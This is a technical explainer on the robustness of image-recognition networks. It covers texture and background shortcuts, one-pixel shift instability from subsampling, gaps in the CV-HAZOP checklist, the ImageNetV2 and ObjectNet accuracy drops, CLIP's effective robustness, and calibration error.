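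Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that many of the cue-conflict images are hard to recognise. When people named the texture in single images, their agreement was only 0.29, where 1 is perfect. CNNs free to choose any ImageNet class named the shape in 4% of cases and the texture in 21%. Shape bias leaves out all other answers, so a network that gets the shape right in 8% of images and the texture in 2% has the same shape bias as one that gets 80% and 20%, although the second uses both cues far better.

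Kim and colleagues therefore built a test from 20 classes, half of them recognisable by shape, such as the hourglass, and half by texture, such as brain coral. Each picture shows one cue in a clean form. The score for a cue is the average of 1/*r*, where *r* is the rank of the right class in the network's list of guesses, so a first place counts 1, a second place ½ and a hundredth place 0.01. The preference for texture is the texture score divided by the sum of both scores. For a standard ResNet-50 it was 0.49, close to an even balance, compared with 0.77 on the old images.

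This is good evidence that ResNet-50 *can* use shape about as well as texture when each is clear. But none of the new pictures sets shape against texture, so the result does not predict how the network will classify an object with the wrong surface. Cue-conflict images are still the more direct test of that, despite their flaws.

The flaws matter to anyone who wants to use shape bias to measure safety. Kim and colleagues stored the numbers in several ResNets with less and less precision, from 32 bits down to 2, which is a common way to make networks smaller. On the old test, shape bias rose while accuracy fell, so someone who looked only at the ratio would think the networks had improved. The new test showed that the networks were responding less to both cues.

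### Newer networks

Several newer kinds of network rely more on shape. A *vision transformer* cuts the image into patches and can relate any patch to any other from the first layer, whereas a CNN's small filters at first combine only neighbouring pixels. But the training seems to matter more than the design. In the suppression test, the plain vision transformer had almost the same profile as the ResNet-50 with modern training. CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with their captions, came closest to people.

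*Vision-language models* connect an image network to a language model so that users can ask questions about a picture. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024), Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues tested many of these models on the original cue-conflict images. When the models chose from a list of classes, their shape bias ranged from 52.9% to 73.8%, compared with about 60% for CLIP, which supplied the image network for many of them. Changing the prompt could lower shape bias to 49% or raise it to 72%. The study used models such as GPT-4V and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which are several generations old, so these figures may not hold for current systems.

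In later work, Kim and colleagues found a statistically significant preference for shape in all the large transformers they tested, both those trained with captions (OpenCLIP) and those trained on images alone (DINOv2). On the old images, only one of the three OpenCLIP models showed this preference. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that networks guided by language during training shifted clearly from texture to shape on a small version of ImageNet. An engineer can therefore expect a recent, large network to be harder to fool with texture than the networks of 2018. But MobileNetV3, which is about the size that fits on a phone, was the most fragile network in the suppression test.

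### Backgrounds and neighbours

In the imagined training run above, the ground was a better cue than the cow. Three experiments from 2018 to 2020 tested whether real networks use surroundings this way.

Beery, Van Horn and Perona used pictures from wildlife cameras in the American Southwest for *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018). Each camera stays in one place and takes a picture when an animal passes, so all its pictures share a background. The researchers trained networks on pictures from some of the cameras, then tested them on new pictures from the same cameras and from cameras elsewhere. The networks made roughly twice as many classification errors at the unfamiliar places, although the animals were of the same species. The background is probably not the only reason, since distance, angle and light also differ between cameras.

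In *Noise or Signal* (2020), Xiao, Engstrom, Ilyas and Madry isolated the effect of the background more strictly. They sorted ImageNet pictures into nine broad classes, cut out the main object, and pasted it onto the background of another picture. In one set the new background came from the same class, so a bird might be pasted onto a branch from another bird picture. In the other it came from a random class. Both sets contain the same unnatural edges from cutting and pasting, so the difference in accuracy between them measures the effect of a misleading background. Networks were less accurate with the random backgrounds. They could also often classify a picture from its background alone, with accuracy well above the 11% expected by chance. When the group picked the worst background for each object, the networks misclassified up to 87.5% of objects that they had otherwise recognised. More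 accurate networks tended to depend less on the background.

The work closest to driving is *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, which Shetty, Schiele and Fritz published in 2019. They removed chosen objects from pictures, filled the holes with plausible computer-generated background, and ran the same segmentation network on each picture before and after. If the labels changed in unedited parts of the picture, the network must have been using the removed object as evidence. They found that the label "sidewalk" depended heavily on cars. This shortcut makes sense, since a strip of pavement beside parked cars usually is a sidewalk, and paving alone can look much like road. When they added pictures with objects removed to the training data, the networks performed better in unusual contexts and no worse on normal pictures.

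Current models still have this problem. In *Concept Regions Matter* (2025), railway tracks in a picture led CLIP to answer "locomotive" or "bullet train" even when the object on the tracks was unrelated. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a test of the vision-language model LLaVA-1.6-7B on pictures that lacked the object. The model reported the absent object in 61% of pictures that showed only a typical background, 65% of those from which it had been painted out, and 56% of those that contained only a related cue. Extra training aimed at these errors cut the rates to between 12% and 23%.

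*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tests 15 large vision-language models on everyday questions about images, and even the strongest often relied on misleading associations. Extra training on artificial examples helped the models with associations they had not encountered before, but somewhat lowered their overall performance. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) compares 194 models on several tasks, one of which asks for the type of a car when both the background and a nearby object suggest the wrong type. Models trained on more data tended to do better at this task, with a correlation of 0.41. Across the comparison, carefully selected training data improved accuracy on the hardest group of pictures by up to 25% over unfiltered data of the same size.

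Context is often useful, however. A dim upright shape is more likely to be a pedestrian on a zebra crossing than on a roof, and a network that ignored this would do worse at night. Removing all dependence on surroundings could therefore increase errors with optical causes.

### What the checklist has on texture and context

Some of the object rows in the *CV-HAZOP Checklist* go beyond optics, and several of them come close to the experiments described here.

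| Experiment | Closest rows | What the rows describe |
|---|---|---|
| One class's shape with another's texture | 446, 455 | A misleading texture, so that the object is confused with another |
| Familiar animal in an unfamiliar place | 281–283, 286 | An object in an unusual or "forbidden" place, which is missed or misread |
| Background without the object | 536 | A scene with no objects, in which the algorithm reports some anyway |
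| Street with its cars removed | 544–546, 581–583 | An emptier scene or unusual arrangement, in which objects are misread |

Row 455, written three years before the experiment, comes close to describing the cat in elephant skin. It applies the guideword "other than", which Zendel and colleagues define as complete substitution, to an object's texture. This case fairly counts in the checklist's favor.

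A team planning tests for a car could still easily have dismissed row 455, because it describes a strange object. The team might have decided that vehicles with misleading surfaces were rare on its roads. The experiment's more important finding concerns ordinary objects. A network that recognises cats by their fur labels normal cats correctly every time, so its weakness stays hidden until the fur is wet, shaved or too far away to see. The wording of row 455 doesn't suggest that a network may be right for a poor reason.

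The guideword "other than" was suitable, but the experts had no parameter called "surroundings" to combine it with. The ten parameters for a single object are position, size, orientation, complexity, level of detail, spectrum, texture, reflectance, transparency and wave properties. Applying "other than" to surroundings would almost certainly have prompted someone to put a familiar object in front of an unfamiliar background. The experts came close when they considered position, in row 283 on out-of-place objects. That row would prompt a test with a cow on a beach, but it is less likely to prompt one with a pedestrian standing in a usual place in front of a newly painted mural.

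The sidewalk experiment is the hardest to derive from the list. Rows 544 to 546 concern scenes with fewer objects than expected, but they cover false alarms, such as a piece of background taken for an object. Row 583 mentions objects that go unrecognised because the relative positions in the scene are unexpected. An analyst would have to connect that row with parked cars and then suspect that their absence could keep a network from recognising the sidewalk. The loss-of-information model gives no reason to suspect this, since every pixel of the sidewalk is still in the image.

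These rows can drop out in practice. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, used the checklist to choose image changes for testing neural networks. They kept 954 of the 1,470 rows and dropped those on the algorithm, including the warnings about training data, because these concern the software and not the image. They then searched 50 ready-made image transformations for ones that matched the remaining rows, and rejected those whose strength could not vary continuously. This left eight for the experiments: colour shifts, contrast, defocus, brightness, frost, colour jitter, compression and noise. None of them gives an object the texture of another class or replaces its background.

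The checklist only partly explains that outcome, because the team's collection of transformations and its need for a sliding scale also narrowed the choice. The basic requirement is broader than the eight changes. If an alteration does not affect a person's decision about an image, it should not affect the software's either. Pasting a car onto another background would be a reasonable test under this rule, as long as people could still recognize the car. The team measured the limits for each of the eight changes with about 2,000 participants.

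## One-pixel shifts: why small movements change a network's answer

Measurements since 2018 show that moving a photograph sideways by one pixel can change a network's answer, even when the image is sharp and evenly lit and shows a familiar object. The moved photograph looks the same to anyone, so by Hu and colleagues' rule the network should give the same answer. Many engineers expected convolutional networks to do this by design, because these networks apply the same small filters at every position.

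### How often the answer changes

Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, tested six pretrained networks: two versions each of VGG16 and ResNet50, plus InceptionResNetV2 and DenseNet121. They took 1,000 random ImageNet pictures and made pairs of images that differed by one pixel, in four ways:

- They cut a random square out of the picture, resized it to fit the network, and then moved the square diagonally by one pixel.
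- They shrank the picture to 100 pixels on its shorter side, placed it on a black field of 224 by 224 pixels, and moved it by one pixel.
- They did the same but filled the field with colours blended from the picture's edges.
- They left the small picture in place on the black field and enlarged it by one pixel.

The top answer of the VGG, ResNet and DenseNet networks changed for 5% to 14% of the cropped squares and 11% to 29% of the small pictures on black. Azulay and Weiss applied one shift to each picture and counted the changes, rather than searching for a shift that would fool the network, as an attacker would.

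The networks had not trained on small pictures surrounded by black, so the cropped squares give a fairer estimate for ordinary photographs. But natural movement can have the same effect as these artificial shifts. In a video of an otter, a barely visible change of posture sharply lowered the probability that InceptionResNetV2 gave to the right class.

### Where the shift gets lost

If a picture moves one pixel to the right, a convolutional filter's responses also move one pixel to the right and otherwise stay the same. Many networks end by averaging each filter's responses over all positions, which gives the same result wherever the responses are. Apart from effects at the image's edges, a network built only from these steps would give the same answer after any shift.

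Real networks also *subsample*. To save computation, some layers keep only every second value in each direction, so the picture's position determines which values are kept. Suppose a filter responds only when an eye is exactly at the centre of its field. If the eye is at an even position, the layer keeps the response, but if the picture moves by one pixel, the response falls on an odd position and the layer discards it.

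Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, gives an example with a single row of numbers. *Max-pooling*, a common form of subsampling, keeps the largest value of each pair. The right-hand column shows the same row shifted one place to the left, with the first value moved to the end.

| | Original | Shifted by one place |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0 |
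| Largest value of each pair | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Sum | 2 | 4 |
| With blurring before subsampling | 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 | 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 |
| Sum | 3 | 3 |

The pattern is the same in both columns, but after the shift the later layers receive twice as much evidence for it. Max-pooling is equivalent to two steps, and the second causes this difference. The first step takes the larger value of every pair of neighbours, including overlapping pairs, which gives 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1. When the input shifts, this output shifts by the same amount. The second step keeps every other value, and whether it keeps the zeros depends on the shift.

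The sampling theorem says that avoiding this problem requires a sampling rate at least twice the highest frequency in the signal. At lower rates, fine patterns appear in the samples as false, coarser ones. This effect, known as *aliasing*, also makes wheels in films seem to turn backwards. Azulay and Weiss prove that when a layer's responses meet the condition, their sum over the grid left after subsampling stays the same when the picture shifts.

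The effect builds up because a network subsamples several times. In InceptionResNetV2 the combined subsampling factor is 60, so the answer is guaranteed to stay the same only if the image shifts by a multiple of 60 pixels both horizontally and vertically, which is true of one shift in 3,600. Azulay and Weiss also trained simple classifiers on the output of intermediate layers. A one-pixel shift changed the answers of classifiers on early layers less than 5% of the time, and the rate rose with depth, as expected if repeated subsampling causes the effect.

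### Why training does not remove the problem

A network could in principle learn to ignore small shifts, because training programs usually crop each picture at random every time, which gives the network many shifted copies. But it is trained to be consistent only on the training pictures, which are rather alike because photographers tend to centre their subject and fill the frame. Most ImageNet pictures of Tibetan terriers, for example, are centred close-ups of the dog's face. A network can do well on them without learning to recognise a small terrier in a corner.

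Two of Azulay and Weiss's experiments support this explanation. In the first, they embedded pictures at different sizes. At about 220 pixels, close to the size that two of the three networks expected, a one-pixel change altered roughly 10% of the answers. At 100 pixels, it altered about 30% for the more modern networks. In the second, they measured how closely each test picture resembled its ten nearest neighbours in the training set. Almost no answers changed for the pictures that resembled their neighbours most, but nearly 30% changed for those that resembled them least, even though all of these pictures were ordinary crops.

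Training networks on more kinds of shifted picture helped them mainly with those kinds. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images, Azulay and Weiss found no sign that networks learned to ignore shifts in general.

### Blurring before subsampling

Zhang's fix for max-pooling inserts a blur between the two steps. In the example, the blur replaces each value with half of itself plus a quarter of each neighbour, and the layer then discards every second value. The two results in the table become much more alike, and their sums become equal.

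Zhang compared ResNet50's answers for two different shifts of the same picture. They agreed 89.2% of the time without blurring and 91.3% with the strongest of the three blurs tested, so about a fifth of the disagreements disappeared. Doubling the number of layers raised agreement by only 0.6 points. Blurring also raised accuracy on ImageNet from 76.2% to 77.0%, although it removes detail. On short sequences in which a picture gradually moves, blurring made the answer change 22% less often from one frame to the next.

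Azulay and Weiss also tested Zhang's networks in their 2019 journal paper and found that most of the disagreements remained. A one-pixel shift changed about 15% of the answers for small embedded pictures and up to 20% for atypical ones.

They explain that a network's other operations can undo the effect of the blur. In their example, two rows that differ only by a shift become 0, 4, 4, 0 and 1, 6, 1, 0 after blurring and subsampling. Both add up to 8, as they should. If the next step sets everything below 5 to zero, the first row becomes all zeros and the second keeps its 6. Networks apply such thresholds after almost every layer, and training sets their levels, so blurring cannot guarantee a stable answer.

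Later designs used other fixes. *Delving Deeper into Anti-aliasing in ConvNets* (2020) describes a network that adapts the strength of its blur to each part of the image. *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020) changes the subsampling, which makes the network completely consistent for *cyclic* shifts, in which pixels that leave one side return on the other. Azulay and Weiss removed subsampling from a small network for CIFAR-10, which made it fully consistent at similar accuracy. For larger images, the extra computation makes this impractical.

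### Shifts that a real camera produces

When a camera turns slightly, one column of the scene leaves the picture and a new one enters on the other side. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, imitated this by taking slightly different crops from a larger picture. They used 1,000 ImageNet pictures in which the object stayed fully visible in every crop.

Their main finding is that a one-pixel shift can significantly change the results for about 40% of images. This figure measures changes in the closest matching image, not in the label. For each picture, they searched 1,300 others of the same class for the one that the network represented most similarly, and they counted a failure if any one-pixel shift produced a different match. Among 1,300 golf balls, many are probably almost equally similar, so a tiny change can alter the match without any practical consequence. The table also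 gives the percentages for labels.

| Network | Label unchanged, random shift of 1 pixel | Label unchanged, worst shift of 1 pixel | Label unchanged, worst shift of up to 9 pixels | Closest match unchanged, worst shift of 1 pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 94.5 | 86.5 | 69.8 | 46.3 |
| OpenCLIP | 94.4 | 85.4 | 65.3 | 57.0 |
| DINOv2 | 97.6 | 93.5 | 84.2 | 62.4 |
| AFC, designed for cyclic shifts | 99.1 | 97.3 | 87.7 | 89.8 |
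| DINOv2 with crop selection | 99.5 | 98.7 | 89.9 | 94.7 |

DINOv2 changed its label less than half as often as the much older ResNet50. OpenCLIP was trained on two billion captioned images but was no more stable than ResNet50, so a large training set does not guarantee stability. In a moving car, successive frames differ by more than a pixel, so a wrong label may last for only one frame, and tracking software can correct it using the labels from other frames. A system that acts on a single picture cannot make this correction.

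The last row of the table shows Shifman and Weiss's own repair, which needs no retraining. A fixed formula scores every possible smaller crop of the image, and the network receives only the crop with the highest score. If the image moves by a pixel, the same crop usually wins again, so the network receives exactly the same input. The method fails only if the winning crop lies so close to the edge that a shift can push it out. For an image *n* pixels wide, crops *k* pixels wide and shifts of up to *Δ* pixels, the probability that no shift changes the answer is at least

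((*n* − *k* + 1 − 2*Δ*) / (*n* − *k* + 1 + 2*Δ*))²

With *n* = 224, *k* = 140 and *Δ* = 1, the guarantee is (83/87)², or 91%. For shifts of up to 9 pixels it falls to 42%, though the measured results are much better. The network also loses the margins of the picture, which reduced DINOv2's accuracy from 84.1% to 82.7%.

### Patches and vision-language models

A vision transformer such as DINOv2 divides an image into patches, often 16 pixels wide, and turns each patch into one list of numbers. The patches form their own sampling grid, so a one-pixel shift moves every edge and corner relative to the patch boundaries. When Shifman and Weiss moved a picture steadily sideways, the probability that DINOv2 gave to the right class rose and fell in waves, which they attribute to the patches.

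*Grid2Matrix* (2026) uses pictures of grids to examine the effect of patch boundaries. The task is to recover the content of every cell from the output of a model's image network. Denser grids were generally harder, but grids of similar density could give very different results, depending on how the cells lined up with the patches. Cells within one patch were easier to recover than cells cut by a boundary.

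Researchers are also working on repairs for transformers. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) redesigns the patch and attention steps to cope with shifts of a fraction of a pixel, which earlier guarantees did not cover. *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers* (2026) describes running the same network with the patch grid in several positions, then aligning and combining the outputs.

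Vision-language models usually contain a transformer of this kind. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) asked such models simple questions about photographs and repeated each question after cyclic sideways shifts of up to 16 pixels. Qwen2.5-VL-7B correctly answered that one picture showed two monarch butterflies, but answered that it did not when the picture was shifted two pixels to the left. Across five open models, 4% to 8% of the answers to shifted pictures differed from the original answer, and 11% to 24% of the pictures had at least one such change. GPT-4o changed its answer at least once for 19% of the pictures and Gemini 2.0 Flash for 17%. Both models are now old. Commercial services can also vary slightly between identical requests, so the shifts may not explain every change.

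Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Representations*, found similar rates for the newer Qwen3-VL-2B, at 6.2% of answers and 16.8% of pictures. Larger models were more accurate but no more stable. Because 694 answers changed from right to wrong and 618 from wrong to right, the changes almost cancel out in an ordinary accuracy score.

Rosenfeld and colleagues found that models were much more likely to be right on questions where their answer stayed the same under small changes. An operator could therefore ask the same question several times with slightly shifted images and be more doubtful if the answers differ.

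### Right once and right every time

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested a broader kind of consistency in 18 models of late 2026. They used 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, grouped into families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated tries and all the variants in a family.

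Part of this drop is arithmetic. A model with a 97% chance of getting each answer right will get four in a row right 89% of the time, if its errors are independent. The questions are also harder for models than everyday ones, because each family started from a question that at least one of five earlier models got wrong.

The 85.8% score doesn't measure vision alone, because the exam includes questions with no image. But visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with perception than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions screened for ambiguity, also reports consistent weaknesses on tasks that people find easy.

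Humanity's First Exam doesn't measure sensitivity to pixel shifts. Its variants change the wording, the objects or the layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). A model that miscounts mugs after someone rearranges them may have failed for reasons unrelated to aliasing.

### Guidewords for the inside of a network

Aliasing inside a network is a weakness in the network's design, and training determines how often it leads to an error. The cause is not optical, because the image reaches the network intact. The checklist's loss-of-information model fits this failure better than it fits reliance on texture or background as shortcuts, because here the network does discard information.

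The same sampling theorem applies to the camera. A sensor with too few pixels to resolve the stripes on a finely striped shirt records broad bands that aren't on the shirt. The checklist gives the camera's electronics their own location but has only one for the entire algorithm, although a network resamples its data several times.

The existing guidewords could have exposed the problem if analysts had applied them to a pooling layer. Applying "more" to the parameter "sampling interval" gives samples too far apart to capture the detail. Applying "other than" to "sampling position" gives a layer that keeps different values from the ones expected, as happens in Zhang's example. Simoncelli and colleagues had already warned in 1992 that systems which combine convolution with subsampling cannot be expected to ignore shifts, but network designers had largely overlooked the warning, so the analysts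 would probably have needed someone who knew signal processing. The guidewords would not have revealed how often answers change, or that atypical pictures are worst affected.

The published checklist rows are less likely to prompt the right test. The rows about an object's position suggest putting the object somewhere unusual, and hardly anyone reading them would think to test the same scene twice with a one-pixel shift.

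The checklist relies on one image to represent all images with the same difficulty. Two crops that differ by one pixel have the same difficulty under any reasonable description, yet a network may get one right and the other wrong. The average over many images can still be reliable, but passing on one image is weak evidence that a system copes with a hazard. Testers could run each image together with its eight neighbouring one-pixel shifts and record how often the answers agree. That takes nine times the computation but no new photographs.

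## New photographs of the same classes: ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet

A benchmark score should predict how often a network will be right about new pictures of the same kinds of object. In 2019 two groups tested this by collecting new photographs of ImageNet's classes, without adding fog, blur or glare. For ImageNetV2, one group followed ImageNet's original collection procedure as closely as it could, and networks lost 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy. For ObjectNet, the other group asked people to photograph household objects at random angles, and networks lost 40 to 45 points.

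### Rebuilding the ImageNet test set

ImageNet's makers searched Flickr and other sites for pictures of each class, then paid workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to pick out the correct ones. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated both steps in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*. They took pictures uploaded to Flickr at about the same time as the originals and showed them to workers in grids of 48, with a definition of the class. At least ten workers judged each picture, and the share who selected it is its *selection frequency*.

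The group also measured the selection frequencies of some original test pictures and drew ten new pictures per class with the same spread of frequencies. After removing wrongly labelled pictures by hand, they had a test set of 10,000 pictures, called ImageNetV2. The best network's accuracy fell from 82.9% on the old set to 72.2% on the new one. ResNet-152's fell from 78.3% to 67.0%, and AlexNet's from 56.5% to 44.0%.

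Chance cannot explain a drop of this size, because with 10,000 pictures the margin of error is about one point. A more worrying possibility was that researchers had spent almost a decade tuning networks to the old test pictures. In that case, the newest networks should have gained less on the new set than on the old one. Instead the ranking hardly changed, and the scores lay close to a straight line:

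new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

For each percentage point of accuracy gained on the old set, networks gained slightly more than one point on the new set. This rules out the usual form of overfitting to a test set, though not a form that lowers every network's accuracy by the same amount. Neither retuning the networks' training settings nor training on part of the new set explained the drop in accuracy.

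The group then varied how it chose pictures from the same pool.

| How the group chose ten pictures per class | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Same spread of frequencies as the original (ImageNetV2) | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Any pictures that at least 70% of workers selected | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The ten pictures that most workers selected | 93% | +2.1 points |

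All three sets were correctly labelled, yet average accuracy varied by 14 points between them, about as much as it differs between the best and worst convolutional networks published since AlexNet. Choosing which correctly labelled pictures to keep can therefore change accuracy as much as years of work on the networks.

### How much of the drop is a statistical artefact

The original test pictures and ImageNetV2 were not equally hard, although their average selection frequencies were almost the same, at 71% and 73%. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) explains why.

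They compare the matching to sorting coins. One pile contains rigged coins that always land heads, and the other contains fair coins. Someone flips every coin ten times and matches the rigged coins with the fair coins that landed heads all ten times. The two groups have identical records, but the fair coins will land heads only about half the time on the next ten flips.

ImageNet's pictures had already passed one selection, so most were clear examples of their class. The new Flickr pool contained many doubtful ones. When eight out of ten workers selected a doubtful picture, its true selection frequency was probably lower than 80%. In a simplified model of this process, the matched set behaves as if a share *n*/(*n* + *a*) of it had the intended spread of frequencies and the rest came from the unfiltered pool. *n* is the number of workers per picture, and *a* describes how the frequencies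 in the pool are distributed. With ten workers and *a* = 4, a value the group uses as an illustration, 29% of the matched set would be no better than unfiltered pictures.

Engstrom and colleagues showed each picture in both sets to 40 new workers. The original pictures averaged 85.2% and the ImageNetV2 pictures 80.7%. After correcting for this difference and the remaining noise, they estimated that only 3.6 (± 1.5) points of the 11.7-point drop were unexplained. The 2019 group's data also support this account, since matching with five workers per picture instead of ten increased the drop from 12 points to 14.

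Given the correction, ImageNetV2 is a somewhat harder test set than the original, so the 12-point drop does not measure how much accuracy networks would lose on an exact copy. But the networks still made the additional errors. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment in which people were about equally accurate on both sets. Pictures slightly less typical of their class seem to trouble networks much more than they trouble people.

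### ObjectNet

In *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) deliberately varied three properties of the photographs, whereas nobody had decided in advance what should differ in ImageNetV2. The researchers asked workers to photograph objects in their own homes, in one of four kinds of room, from one of three viewpoints and in one of 50 rotations. A phone app showed the worker a box turning into the required position, then laid the box over the camera image as a guide. The workers never saw an example photograph, since an example might have led them to choose a typical chair or teapot.

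Almost 6,000 workers sent in 95,824 pictures for ObjectNet, and 50,000 passed the checks. These show 313 classes, 113 of which are also in ImageNet. In most pictures the object is near the centre and barely obscured, and the workers had to confirm that the picture was not too blurry. ResNet-152 correctly classified only 29% of the pictures from the shared classes. In a preliminary test, seven people identified which objects were present with around 95% accuracy.

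Retraining the last layer of ResNet-152 on ObjectNet pictures helped less than such retraining usually does. The model's accuracy rose to 39% with eight pictures per class and to 50% with 64. On eleven other datasets, training on eight pictures per class raised accuracy by about 37 points on average.

Barbu and colleagues also tried to measure the effect of each property. For each class, they ranked the rooms by the network's accuracy, then averaged over classes. The gap between best and worst was 15 points for rooms and viewpoints, and 20 for rotations. However, ranking creates a gap even if the room makes no difference. A class has about 160 pictures, or 40 per room. If a network is right 29% of the time in every room, chance alone will put the best of the four rooms about 15 points above the worst. Rotation and viewpoint probably matter, but these figures are weak evidence of how much.

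Other objects in the photographs also cause part of the drop. ImageNet pictures usually show one main object, while a kitchen photograph also contains a worktop and a kettle. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) reports that accuracy rose when networks received only the part of the picture around the labelled object. The gain was about 10 to 15 points over the published results, and 20 to 30 points when full and cropped pictures were both tested with the paper's own code. Accuracy for bananas rose from 27% to 70%. The networks still did much worse than on ImageNet.

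### Effective robustness

A network that is better on ImageNet usually does better on new photographs too, so a high score on ImageNetV2 may only reflect general accuracy. Taori and colleagues therefore measure *effective robustness*, the accuracy on the new set minus the accuracy that the old score predicts:

effective robustness = new accuracy − predicted new accuracy

The prediction comes from a curve fitted to ordinary ImageNet networks, which the straight line above approximates well enough for a worked example. One small version of CLIP scores 63.4% on ImageNet and 56.0% on ImageNetV2. The line predicts 1.11 × 63.4 − 20.2 = 50.2%, so its effective robustness is 56.0 − 50.2 = 5.8 points. The best network in the 2019 study scored far higher on both sets, but its effective robustness was only 0.4 points, because it scored 72.2% on ImageNetV2 and the line predicts 71.8%.

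Taori and colleagues tested 204 networks, 86 of which had special training or designs meant to make them robust. Many of these methods were developed against artificial changes such as added noise, blur, fog and snow. Success on these changes predicted success on new photographs weakly at most. Someone testing with an optical checklist can therefore see a network improve on every simulated fog image without getting any better at classifying ordinary pictures that someone else took.

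Only larger and more varied training data helped across several kinds of new photograph, though not always. On such tests, one network trained on a billion Instagram pictures had an effective robustness of 1.5 points, while another trained on 300 million pictures collected by Google had −0.23 points.

### Why CLIP did better

CLIP made a much larger difference. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) reports that CLIP closed up to 75% of the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on new kinds of picture. It did this without training on ImageNet's labels, by comparing each picture with the class names. Almost all of this advantage disappeared after full training on labelled ImageNet pictures. An engineer who adapts such a model to a narrow dataset could therefore lose much of the robustness they chose it for.

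CLIP's captions could plausibly explain its robustness, since they describe a picture more fully than a label does. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* by recovering the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet pictures. They trained one network on the pictures with this text and another on the same pictures with ordinary labels. The text brought no gain in effective robustness. In a separate experiment, they took a varied collection of captioned pictures and labelled them by searching the captions for class names, without a language model. A network trained on these labels matched the effective robustness of one trained with CLIP's method on the same collection. They conclude that the variety of the pictures is the main cause, and that captions help indirectly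 by sparing researchers from labelling so varied a collection.

CLIP may instead score well on new photographs because its training data, hundreds of millions of web pictures, includes some very like the test images. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) argues that such overlap raises CLIP's scores and that the original check for it was not rigorous. The paper's evidence comes from a small part of CLIP's training data.

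Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, tested the effect of similarity between training and test pictures by removing training pictures and retraining. They started with 200 million captioned web pictures plus ImageNet. For each test set, they removed every training picture that resembled a test picture more closely than any ImageNet training picture did.

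| Test set | Pictures removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 274,325 | 59.7% | 59.8% |
| ObjectNet | 266,025 | 44.0% | 43.7% |
| Sketches of ImageNet classes | 8,342,783 | 50.2% | 44.8% |

Similar training pictures clearly helped CLIP on sketches, but most of its advantage remained without them, since an ordinary ImageNet network with the same ImageNet accuracy would score only about 14% on sketches. For ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, the web collection was hardly closer to the test pictures than ImageNet itself, so there was little overlap to remove. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) reports a compatible result. Removing artistic styles from the training data changed effective robustness on stylised pictures but barely changed it on natural photographs.

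Variety therefore explains the results on ordinary photographs better than overlap does, although nobody has shown which kind of variety matters. Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained a small version of CLIP, so the ObjectNet scores in the table can't be used to judge the best networks of 2026.

### When confidence stays high

Lost accuracy is less dangerous if confidence falls with it, because a car can then slow down or hand over control. *Expected calibration error*, or ECE, measures how well the two agree. A tester sorts the network's answers into bins by confidence and calculates

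ECE = Σⱼ (*n*ⱼ/*n*) × |accuracyⱼ − confidenceⱼ|

where *n*ⱼ is the number of answers in bin *j* and *n* the total number. Here is an invented example with 100 answers.

| Confidence | Answers | Average confidence | Share right | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 65% | 20 | 55% | 55% | 0.2 × 0 = 0 |
| 65% to 85% | 30 | 75% | 70% | 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015 |
| Above 85% | 50 | 95% | 80% | 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.075 |

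The ECE is 0.09. Most of it comes from the answers given at 95% confidence, one in five of which is wrong. The formula uses only the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy, so an underconfident network can have the same ECE as an overconfident one.

In 2017 Guo and colleagues found that the ResNets and DenseNets of the time were systematically overconfident. They proposed *temperature scaling*, which divides all of a network's scores by a number *T* before converting them into probabilities. If a network gives two classes scores of 4 and 0, its confidence is 98%. Setting *T* = 2 changes the scores to 2 and 0 and lowers the confidence to 88%, but the answer stays the same. Engineers choose *T* using familiar pictures, so it may be wrong for unfamiliar ones. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) cites a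 2019 paper by Ovadia and colleagues on the problem that calibration gets worse when the data change.

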